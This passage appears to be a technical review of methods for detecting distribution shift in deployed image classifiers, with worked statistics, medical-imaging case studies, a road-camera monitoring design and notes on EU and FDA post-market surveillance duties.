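A related method, by Garg and colleagues (2022), chooses a confidence threshold on labelled reference data. If the model's accuracy there is 90%, the threshold is set so that its confidence exceeds it on 90% of the reference images. If confidence exceeds the threshold on only 75% of the images in the window, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The method assumes that the relation between confidence and correctness carries over to the new images. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) points out that such correlations don't always hold, so the estimates carry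 no guarantee.

Sabour and colleagues measured how calibration changes on ImageNet-C. They used the *expected calibration error*, which groups images by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table shows results for a ViT-B/16 classifier at severity 5.

| Corruption | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 53.1% | 2.7% |
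| Gaussian noise | 56.7% | 12.9% |
| Contrast | 32.6% | 20.5% |
| Frost | 62.5% | 21.0% |
| Fog | 65.7% | 48.1% |

The average confidence can't differ from the accuracy by more than this error, so for motion blur it would have been a very good estimate of the accuracy.

For fog, average confidence could have been a very poor estimate of accuracy. The classifier misclassified 34.3% of the foggy images, so overconfidence can account for at most 34.3 points of the 48.1-point gap between confidence and accuracy, and the rest must be underconfidence. If the whole gap is underconfidence, average confidence was about 18% while accuracy was about 66%, and an operator relying on average confidence would have thought the classifier was failing on most images.

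### Predicting the model's errors

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. The predictions can be rough because the monitor uses them only to flag inputs where the error is probably large. They use labelled reference data to set the cut-off so that fewer than 20% of the flagged inputs are false flags, inputs on which the deployed model did well. The monitor then tracks the share of inputs it flags in deployment, using bounds that hold at all times, as in risk tracking.

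The false alarm guarantee assumes that false flags make up no larger a share of the deployment stream than of the reference set. Suppose the second model flags 10% of reference images, and false flags make up 2% of all reference images, leaving 8% that are real errors. If it flags 25% of deployment images, the assumption implies that at least 23% of deployment images are real errors. But fog might confuse the second model more than the deployed one. If false flags rose to 17%, flagged real errors would still make up 8% of all images, and the alarm could be false.

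Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on face photographs from the CelebA dataset, using a classifier that did poorly on blond men. After the first 4,990 images, almost all the images in the stream showed blond men. The monitor's bound stayed fairly close to the bound calculated from true errors, while a monitor that averaged the predicted errors raised its alarm much later.

This test used one simulated stream, and the second model had been trained on labelled data from the same collection, which includes blond men. It would have no labelled examples of a new kind of fog. The larger experiments used tabular data instead of images. On US census records from other states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of harmful shifts.

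*WATCH* (2025), by Prinster and colleagues, changes the conformal test martingale so that mild covariate shift doesn't count as evidence. It weights earlier observations to allow for the change in inputs, and raises an alarm if the new scores still don't fit the weighted earlier ones. This requires good estimates of the weights and enough overlap between old and new images. If the score measures prediction error, it also requires labels. If thick fog never occurred in the reference images, the method would have no suitable images to reweight. An alarm would then be appropriate, but the size of the accuracy loss would still be unknown.

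### Feature drift and error on ImageNet-C

If larger shifts reliably caused more errors, the size of a shift could serve as a rough measure of harm. In October 2026, Sabour and colleagues reported evidence of such a relation. They passed each ImageNet-C image and its clean original through the same ViT-B/16 and measured the distance between the two images' features at every layer. They divided these distances by the typical size of the clean features, then averaged over images and layers to get one drift value for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity.

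Drift and error rate had a correlation of 0.78. Some correlation was expected because raising the corruption severity increases both. Within a single severity level, the correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Subtracting each level's average from both quantities gave a correlation of 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.77. Results on CIFAR-100-C were similar, with a correlation of 0.73 overall and 0.63 after the same adjustment.

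The finding supports using feature drift to guess which corruptions will reduce this network's accuracy more, but not to estimate that accuracy precisely. With a correlation of 0.53, a straight-line prediction from drift has a typical error only about 15% smaller than predicting the average accuracy every time.

A deployed monitor also can't measure this kind of drift, because it has no clean copy of each foggy image. It can only compare groups of different photographs, where variation between scenes may hide the drift. All 75 conditions are forms of image damage, and none resembles COIL-100's new viewing angles, so the experiment can't show that a large feature shift is usually harmful.

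### Two hospitals with opposite results

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) compared input shift with output confidence on real images. The study used PathGen-CLIP, which matches microscope images with text descriptions, to identify tumours in tissue samples. The reference images came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner. Two other hospitals, each with a different scanner, provided 20 batches of 5,000 images each, half of them showing tumours.

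The AUC measures performance as the probability that a random tumour image gets a higher tumour score than a random normal one. The confidence index is twice the average distance of the predicted tumour probability from 0.5, so it runs from 0 to 1. The shift scores are multiples of the variation within the reference hospitals.

| Measure | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | About 25 times | About 25 times |
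| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUC | About −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Both hospitals had large input shifts, but the model became much worse at one and slightly better at the other. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies, was larger at the hospital where the model improved. The model's confidence changed in the same direction as its performance at both hospitals.

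Guan and Zhou conclude that confidence closely tracks degradation, but data from two hospitals are weak support for this. The 20 batches from each hospital share its scanner and staining, so they don't count as 20 separate shifts. If confidence were unrelated to performance and equally likely to rise or fall, it would still move in the right direction at both hospitals one time in four.

The two measures also need not change together. Moving every predicted probability halfway towards 0.5 would halve the confidence index but leave the AUC unchanged, because the scores would stay in the same order. The result is much stronger as evidence against treating input shift as a measure of harm, since one clear counterexample is enough.

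### Should every shift raise an alarm?

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that monitors should ignore harmless shifts. Images change constantly, and needless alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. If one in ten detectable shifts is harmful, nine in ten alarms that correctly detect a shift lead to an unnecessary intervention. Larger windows make this worse because they make smaller changes detectable.

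Supporters of alarms on any shift can reply that an alarm need not lead to retraining, but can prompt someone to inspect the scanner or label some images. An input test can also raise an alarm earlier than a monitor that relies on labels. Suppose a hospital takes 40 scans a day and biopsy results arrive after three weeks. A test on one image score can detect a shift of half a standard deviation with 63 scans, which takes two days. A monitor that needs 400 labels would take ten days to collect the scans and another three weeks to receive the last results. Guan and Zhou recommend input tests for early warning and output confidence as a more direct sign of harm.

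The counterargument is that an early warning helps only if people act on it, and staff who have investigated many harmless alarms may not look carefully at the next one. Estimates of accuracy loss that don't require labels can help staff decide which alarms to investigate first. However, the assumptions behind these estimates are most doubtful when images are corrupted in unfamiliar ways, which is when staff most need an estimate.

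A sensible compromise is for the operator to label images when an input alarm goes off, then use the labels to decide whether to retrain or withdraw the model. The operator should also label a few randomly chosen images every week when there is no alarm. This can catch changes that the input monitor would miss, such as the eye clinic's new referral threshold, which made old answers wrong without changing any images.

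## What happens when these tests are used on real image streams?

On real image streams, two-sample tests can raise far more false alarms than their significance level allows, because neighbouring images resemble each other and normal conditions change with the hour and the season. Most of the experiments described so far avoid both problems by drawing images at random from a fixed collection.

### Neighbouring frames

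Suppose the brightness of neighbouring video frames has correlation $\rho$, and the correlation fades to $\rho^2$ for frames two apart, $\rho^3$ for frames three apart, and so on. The mean of $n$ frames then varies about as much as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent images. With $\rho = 0.9$, 1,000 frames carry about as much information on the mean as 53 independent ones. A test that treats them as 1,000 independent images uses a standard error 4.4 times too small. If it compares two such stretches from an unchanged camera at the 5% level, it raises a false alarm about 65% of the time.

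The simplest remedy is to discard frames. Keeping every 22nd frame lowers the correlation between neighbours to about 0.1 and the false alarm rate to about 8%. The 45 remaining frames carry as much information as 37 independent ones, so the share of information lost is much smaller than the share of frames discarded.

Discarding frames doesn't help against slow changes such as weather. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) measured the resulting false alarms on real data streams, though not on images. When alarm thresholds were set on shuffled data, the false alarm rate on two streams in their original order was between 68% and 99%. Correcting for the correlation in the first 600 observations still left the rate at 56% to 74%, because such a short stretch misses slow variation. Setting thresholds on data in the original order removed the false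 alarms, but left the detectors with almost no power against the corruption they were meant to detect. The paper attributes the false alarms that remained after the correction to real changes in the data within each class. The null hypothesis of an unchanged distribution is false on such a stream, even when nothing is broken.

### Shuffling blocks

A permutation test can preserve short-range correlation by shuffling whole blocks of images, such as all the images from one day. Shuffling whole mammography examinations, as Roschewitz and colleagues did, is an easy case because each examination came from a different patient. Consecutive days are harder because fog on one day makes fog on the next more likely. *DOMIC* proves that block shuffling gives an exact test if the blocks are exchangeable and the analyst fixes their length in advance. It also notes that short-range correlation does not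 by itself make neighbouring blocks exchangeable.

Longer blocks may reduce the dependence between blocks but leave fewer arrangements to compare. If each block is a day, a new day counts as a single observation, so reaching a p-value of 0.01 takes 99 reference days, however many images each day contains.

Some permutation tests shift a series in time instead, which keeps its internal order. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes this approach and cites proofs that related tests are valid for long dependent series. Those proofs assume the series is stationary, meaning its distribution doesn't change over time. Images from a camera that records from summer into winter violate that assumption.

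### Context-aware drift detection

Suppose a junction camera's images have an average brightness of 10 by day and 4 by night, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The reference sample is half day and half night, so its mean is 7. A test on mean brightness will raise an alarm every night. If a film on the lens then scatters the street lighting and raises the night average to 5, that average moves closer to the reference mean, so the fault makes the test statistic smaller. A comparison with night images alone would reveal a shift of one standard deviation.

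With two clear categories, the operator can simply select the matching reference images. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, developed a method for contexts that vary gradually or in combination, such as time, weather or the mix of object types. It tests whether images with the same context $c$ have the same distribution in the reference and the window:

1. Set aside the contexts of some window images, for example 25% of them.
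2. For each of these contexts, compute a weighted MMD in which images with a similar context count most.
3. Average the results to get the test statistic.
4. Train a model to estimate the probability that an image with context $c$ came from the window.
5. Reassign the labels "reference" and "window" at random with those probabilities, recompute the statistic many times, and derive the p-value from the results.

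Ordinary shuffling would put daytime images into a night window, creating arrangements unlike the observed one. Step 5 avoids this by keeping the association between context and sample.

In simulations, ordinary two-sample tests raised far too many false alarms when the range of contexts narrowed even slightly, while the context-aware test stayed close to its nominal false-alarm rate. Cobb and Van Looveren also tried the context-aware test on ImageNet photographs in six broad classes, using a model's predictions as the context. It remained well calibrated when the window contained only some of the predicted classes. It had more power than ordinary MMD when the images within one or two classes changed, and about the same power when three or more changed.

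The method requires reference images for every context that occurs in deployment, so a reference sample taken in summer provides no baseline for normal images of snow. It also assumes that images are independent once their contexts are known, but neighbouring frames of the same truck are not independent. If measured brightness were used as the context, the camera could darken without triggering an alarm. Using the time of day avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the state of the lens.

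### Retinal screening

Medical studies test these methods on real differences between patients and equipment, but many still draw the windows of images at random. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) used 130,486 photographs of the retina from several Californian hospitals. The model in the study graded diabetic eye disease and identified between 50% and 79% of the patients who needed referral, depending on their ethnic group. A change in the mix of patients could therefore change how many cases the model misses.

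They simulated such changes by filling the window with one subgroup and compared a classifier two-sample test (C2ST), a deep-kernel MMD test and KS tests on the grading model's outputs. The table gives detection rates in percent after training on 1,000 images from each side. The columns count only the additional images used for the test.

| Window contains only | Test | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 500 |
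|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | C2ST | 36 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Images of merely adequate quality | C2ST | 14 | 47 | 81 | 100 |
| Images of merely adequate quality | Deep kernel | 8 | 12 | 15 | 42 |
| Women | C2ST | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Detecting the quality change 81% of the time thus took 1,100 window images, not 100. With 30,000 training images, C2ST detected the change to images from women alone in 79% of trials. KS tests on the model's outputs needed no training on window images, and with 100 images they detected the presence of patients with other eye diseases every time.

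Koch and colleagues conclude that C2ST was the best of the three tests, and suggest that the deep kernel is harder to train. But the difference may be due more to the network than to the test, because their C2ST used a large network, ResNet-50. With a small network similar to the deep kernel's, C2ST detected the quality change in only 18% of trials with 500 images, compared with 42% for the deep kernel.

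### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a natural shift caused by the COVID-19 pandemic. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, covering January 2016 to December 2020, and ran MMD on autoencoder features combined with the outputs of a classifier for 14 findings. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay, while the classifier's average AUC hardly changed.

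The stable AUC doesn't show that the classifier handled COVID-19 patients well, because it averages over all 14 findings and all patients. The test may also have detected changes other than COVID-19 itself, since patients with other illnesses came to hospital less often during the pandemic. Kore and colleagues didn't correct the p-values for repeated testing, so a single value below 0.05 is weak evidence.

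Both samples moved forward through time. Each normally contained 500 images from a 30-day period, with 30 days between the two periods. A monitor like this measures recent change, not difference from the conditions in which the model was validated. The alarms stop once a permanent change has entered both samples, and a slow decline in image quality might never trigger an alarm.

They also added extra patients of one type to windows of 4,000 images. The test detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% addition of patients over 65. Part of the reason is that people over 65 already made up 62% of patients, so the 30% addition raised their share by only 11 points. The 5% addition raised the share of young patients, originally 6%, by almost 5 points. The remaining difference suggests that X-rays of young patients stand out more. For added male patients, the p-value never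 fell below 0.1 with 500 images. With 4,000 images, which a small hospital might take months to collect, it fell below 0.05 at a 40% addition.

### CheXstray

In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) replayed a year of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital in date order. Every day they compared the last 30 days with the 2013 images, using patient and scanner records, autoencoder features and the model's outputs. They found p-values too noisy, so they tracked the KS and chi-squared statistics instead. To allow for normal fluctuation, they standardized each statistic using its mean and standard deviation over the 30-day windows of 2013. They then combined the results into one weighted score, which falls as the images drift.

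Their sampling method may explain some of the noise in the p-values. For each comparison, they drew 2,500 images with replacement from a window that held about 950 on average. Treating these draws as 2,500 independent images exaggerates the evidence.

Scaling by past fluctuation is sound because it accounts for both correlation and ordinary variation. But successive windows share 29 of their 30 days, and a year contains only 12 windows that don't overlap. That is too few to estimate the score that a hospital would exceed 1% of the time if its data hadn't changed.

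Soin and colleagues added side views to the image stream of a model trained on frontal X-rays. Its AUC fell from above 0.90 to about 0.85, and the score fell to about −4. With side views alone, the AUC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. Checking the recorded view position would have caught this fault without any statistics. In a harder experiment, they used no scanner records and added three pediatric X-rays for every original one. The score again fell sharply, but the AUC for pneumonia fell less.

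### Separating a change in prevalence from a change in images

After an alarm, a hospital needs to know whether more patients are ill or the images look different. Adjusting the model's probabilities for a new prevalence can correct for an increase in illness, but may make the predictions worse if the cause is a new scanner. To tell the two apart, Roschewitz and colleagues first estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.

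Let $w_i$ be the new frequency of class $i$ divided by its old frequency, and $f_i(x)$ the model's probability for that class. If only the class frequencies have changed, the correct weights satisfy

$$\text{average over new images of } \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j f_j(x)} = \text{old frequency of class } i.$$

The method searches for the weights that come closest to this. For example, suppose 10% of the reference patients were ill, and a perfect classifier identifies 30 of 100 new patients as ill. A weight of 3 for illness makes each ill patient count as one third, so the 30 count as 10, which matches the old frequency. The estimated new prevalence is therefore 30%.

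The method then resamples the reference images so that 30% of them show the disease, and tests the image features again. If they still differ, prevalence alone can't explain the shift, and the method also checks the model's outputs. If the outputs differed before resampling but not afterwards, it reports both prevalence shift and covariate shift. Otherwise it reports covariate shift alone.

| True cause | Window size | Correctly identified |
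|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 images (250 examinations for mammograms) | 89% |
| Both prevalence and images | 1,000 images | 85% |

These averages cover X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, with 200 random draws for each setting. When there was no shift, the detection step raised false alarms at about the intended 5% rate, and slightly more often on mammograms.

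The method's logic creates two weaknesses. It attributes a shift to prevalence when the second test finds nothing, so it can miss a real change in the images when the window is small. The prevalence estimate also assumes that images within each class look as before. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look ill to the model, the estimated prevalence rises, and the resampled reference may then match the new outputs. The method would report a change in both prevalence and images when only the scanner had changed.

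### Software tools on aerial photographs

Operators can run many of these tests with existing software. Almansour and Tonguz compared three open-source libraries in a November 2026 experiment on aerial photographs. Alibi-Detect and NannyML compare windows of images with a reference, while PyTorch-OOD scores single images. Alibi-Detect also includes the context-aware test. The classifiers were trained on the RESISC45 collection, and the shifted images came from two others, AID and UCMerced. The table shows how far accuracy fell.

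| Network | RESISC45 to AID | RESISC45 to UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% to 88.2% | 98.2% to 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% to 91.0% | 98.4% to 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% to 93.3% | 98.8% to 91.5% |

For ResNet-18 on UCMerced with windows of 16 images, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test consistently detected the shift, while NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, rarely did. The Hellinger distance did better with windows of 32 and 64 images. Alibi-Detect's implementation of the KS test also ran faster than NannyML's.

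The detection rates cover only shifted windows, and the paper's main text gives no false alarm rate for unshifted ones. A detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%, so the comparison can't show whether the Cramér–von Mises test was more powerful or just more prone to raising alarms. An operator choosing between the libraries should first run them on clean images from the same camera to measure their false alarm rates.

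The single-image detectors separated shifted from normal images only moderately. The one that uses the classifier's highest class probability had an AUC of 0.724, and catching 95% of the shifted images meant flagging 83% of the normal ones. The same score could still work well on a window of images. If the scores follow bell curves, that AUC corresponds to a shift of 0.84 standard deviations, and a comparison of mean scores would have 80% power with about 22 images per sample.

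Default settings can also make a test miss drift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring of tabular data in which one variable drifted. KS tests detected the drift on up to 90% of the affected days, while MMD with its default kernel detected almost nothing. MMD's very low false alarm rate in that study therefore doesn't show that it is a good detector.

### A taxiing aircraft and a docking robot

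Luo, Sinha and colleagues dealt with correlated frames in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) by using one image per episode. In a flight simulator, each episode was one taxi run along a runway and produced about 30 images. A small network received one new and one old image in random order and predicted which was newer. If nothing had changed, it could be right only half the time on average.

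Each guess multiplied a running score by 1.46 if correct and by 0.54 if wrong, and the alarm went off at 100. The score is a test martingale, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 1%. Because $1.46^{12}$ is about 95, even a network that always guessed correctly would need 13 episodes to raise the alarm.

The network was trained on morning and afternoon images, then received evening images as daylight faded. The new method raised an alarm after 14.45 episodes on average, close to the minimum. A conformal martingale took 161 episodes, and a version of it using features from a pretrained network took 37. Over 100 trials, the new method missed no shifts, the conformal martingale missed 34, and the version with pretrained features missed 1. In 300 trials without a shift, the new method raised two false alarms.

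Luo and colleagues also tested a small robot that used a camera to approach a docking target. After each episode, they covered the target with another white strip. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed to dock at episode 30. This single sequence shows that an early warning is possible, but not how often one would come in time. The method is too slow to catch a fault that causes an accident in its first few episodes.

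### A monitoring design for one camera

Suppose the junction camera supplies 2,400 images a day, or one every 36 seconds. The table shows the consequences of testing one score at the 1% level, assuming independent images and a very large reference sample. The last column gives the shift that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Window | Time to fill | Tests a day | Average time between false alarms | Detectable shift |
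|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images | 1 hour | 24 | 4.2 days | 0.34 standard deviations |
| 600 images | 6 hours | 4 | 25 days | 0.14 standard deviations |
| 2,400 images | 24 hours | 1 | 100 days | 0.07 standard deviations |

The delay is longer than the time it takes to fill a window, because a fault usually begins partway through one. With six-hour windows, the first window that contains only faulty images ends between 6 and 12 hours after the fault begins.

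Hourly tests can also have a false alarm every 25 days if the operator lowers their level to 0.17%. They then detect a shift of 0.40 standard deviations. A road camera could reasonably run both hourly and six-hour tests, because a suddenly blocked lens needs a quicker response than a slowly ageing sensor. Together the tests would give a false alarm about every 12 or 13 days. An operator who needs to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm should use an anytime-valid monitor.

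The reference set should come from the validation period, when the model's accuracy was known, and should cover every hour of the day, weekdays and weekends, and as much weather as possible. It should stay fixed, because updating it with new images from the stream would hide a fault that develops slowly. The operator compares each window with reference images from the same hours of the day.

The monitor should combine the model's outputs with general image features. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) applied 30 image changes to chest X-rays and tested windows of 200 images with two classifiers. At the 5% level, MMD detected 97% of cases using 64 components of the network's features and 52% using five of its outputs. At the 1% level, it detected 90% and 42%, so the stricter level reduced power only a little. Each test raised one or two alarms in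 30 clean windows. The camera's operator could add simple measurements of sharpness and brightness, which make an alarm easier to explain.

The false alarm rates in the table will be too low if weather affects whole windows at once. The operator should therefore set the threshold by computing the test statistic for past windows in their original order, comparing each with reference images from other days. Four weeks provide 112 six-hour windows, but only 28 for each part of the day. A new night window ranked against 28 earlier night windows can't have a p-value below 1/29, or 3.4%.

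One solution is to standardize each window's value using the mean and standard deviation for its part of the day, then pool all 112 windows. A new window that exceeds all of them has a p-value of 1/113, just under 1%. This assumes that the scaled values have the same distribution by day and by night. Windows from the same day also share its weather, so the 112 windows contain less information than 112 independent ones would. Four weeks of June data include no snow, so the operator should expect extra alarms in the first winter.

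Before relying on the monitor, the operator should blur and darken some held-back images from the same camera and measure how often the monitor detects the damage.

### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends partly on which test raised the alarm. Badea and colleagues changed a network's internal features in directions that left all 18 of its outputs the same. The feature test raised an alarm in all six cases, and the output test never did. Badea and colleagues suggest that a feature alarm justifies investigating how the images were produced and processed, while a signal tied to a specific loss of performance could justify human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier model.

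For the junction camera, the response could follow this order:

1. Check for repeated frames, a software update, or a change in compression or resizing.
2. Compare the most unusual window images with reference images from the same hour.
3. Check the next window. A second alarm strengthens the evidence for a lasting fault, but bad weather can also persist for more than six hours.
4. Label about 200 randomly chosen recent images. If the model is 90% accurate, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.
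5. Clean or replace the equipment, restrict the model's use or retrain it if accuracy has fallen too far.

If the change is permanent but harmless, as with a new lens that doesn't affect accuracy, the operator can add labelled images from the new conditions to the reference. Otherwise, the monitor will keep raising alarms about a change already investigated. The operator should write down who makes each decision and how quickly, because hourly tests are of little use if nobody reads the alarms for days.

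### Monitoring duties for medical devices

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor a device's performance and safety throughout its lifetime. According to Koch and colleagues (2024), Article 83 requires the manufacturer to maintain a post-market surveillance system, and Article 84 covers the plan for it. If monitoring shows that corrective action is necessary, the manufacturer must take it and inform the authorities. Articles 85 and 86 cover the reports.

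The duties they describe don't require a particular shift test, window size or alarm threshold. Koch and colleagues propose periodic two-sample tests as one way to meet these duties. After an alarm, the manufacturer would look for the cause and update its assessment of the device's benefits and risks, but not every detected shift would require corrective action. The manufacturer is responsible for meeting these duties. It needs access to images from the hospitals that use its product and must protect patients' data.

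Soin and colleagues warned in 2022 that the US approval process could discourage monitoring, because a manufacturer that found a fault and updated its model might have to apply for approval again. Koch and colleagues mention a newer option from the Food and Drug Administration, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a model in advance. They present it as part of a broader move by regulators and manufacturers towards stronger monitoring after release.
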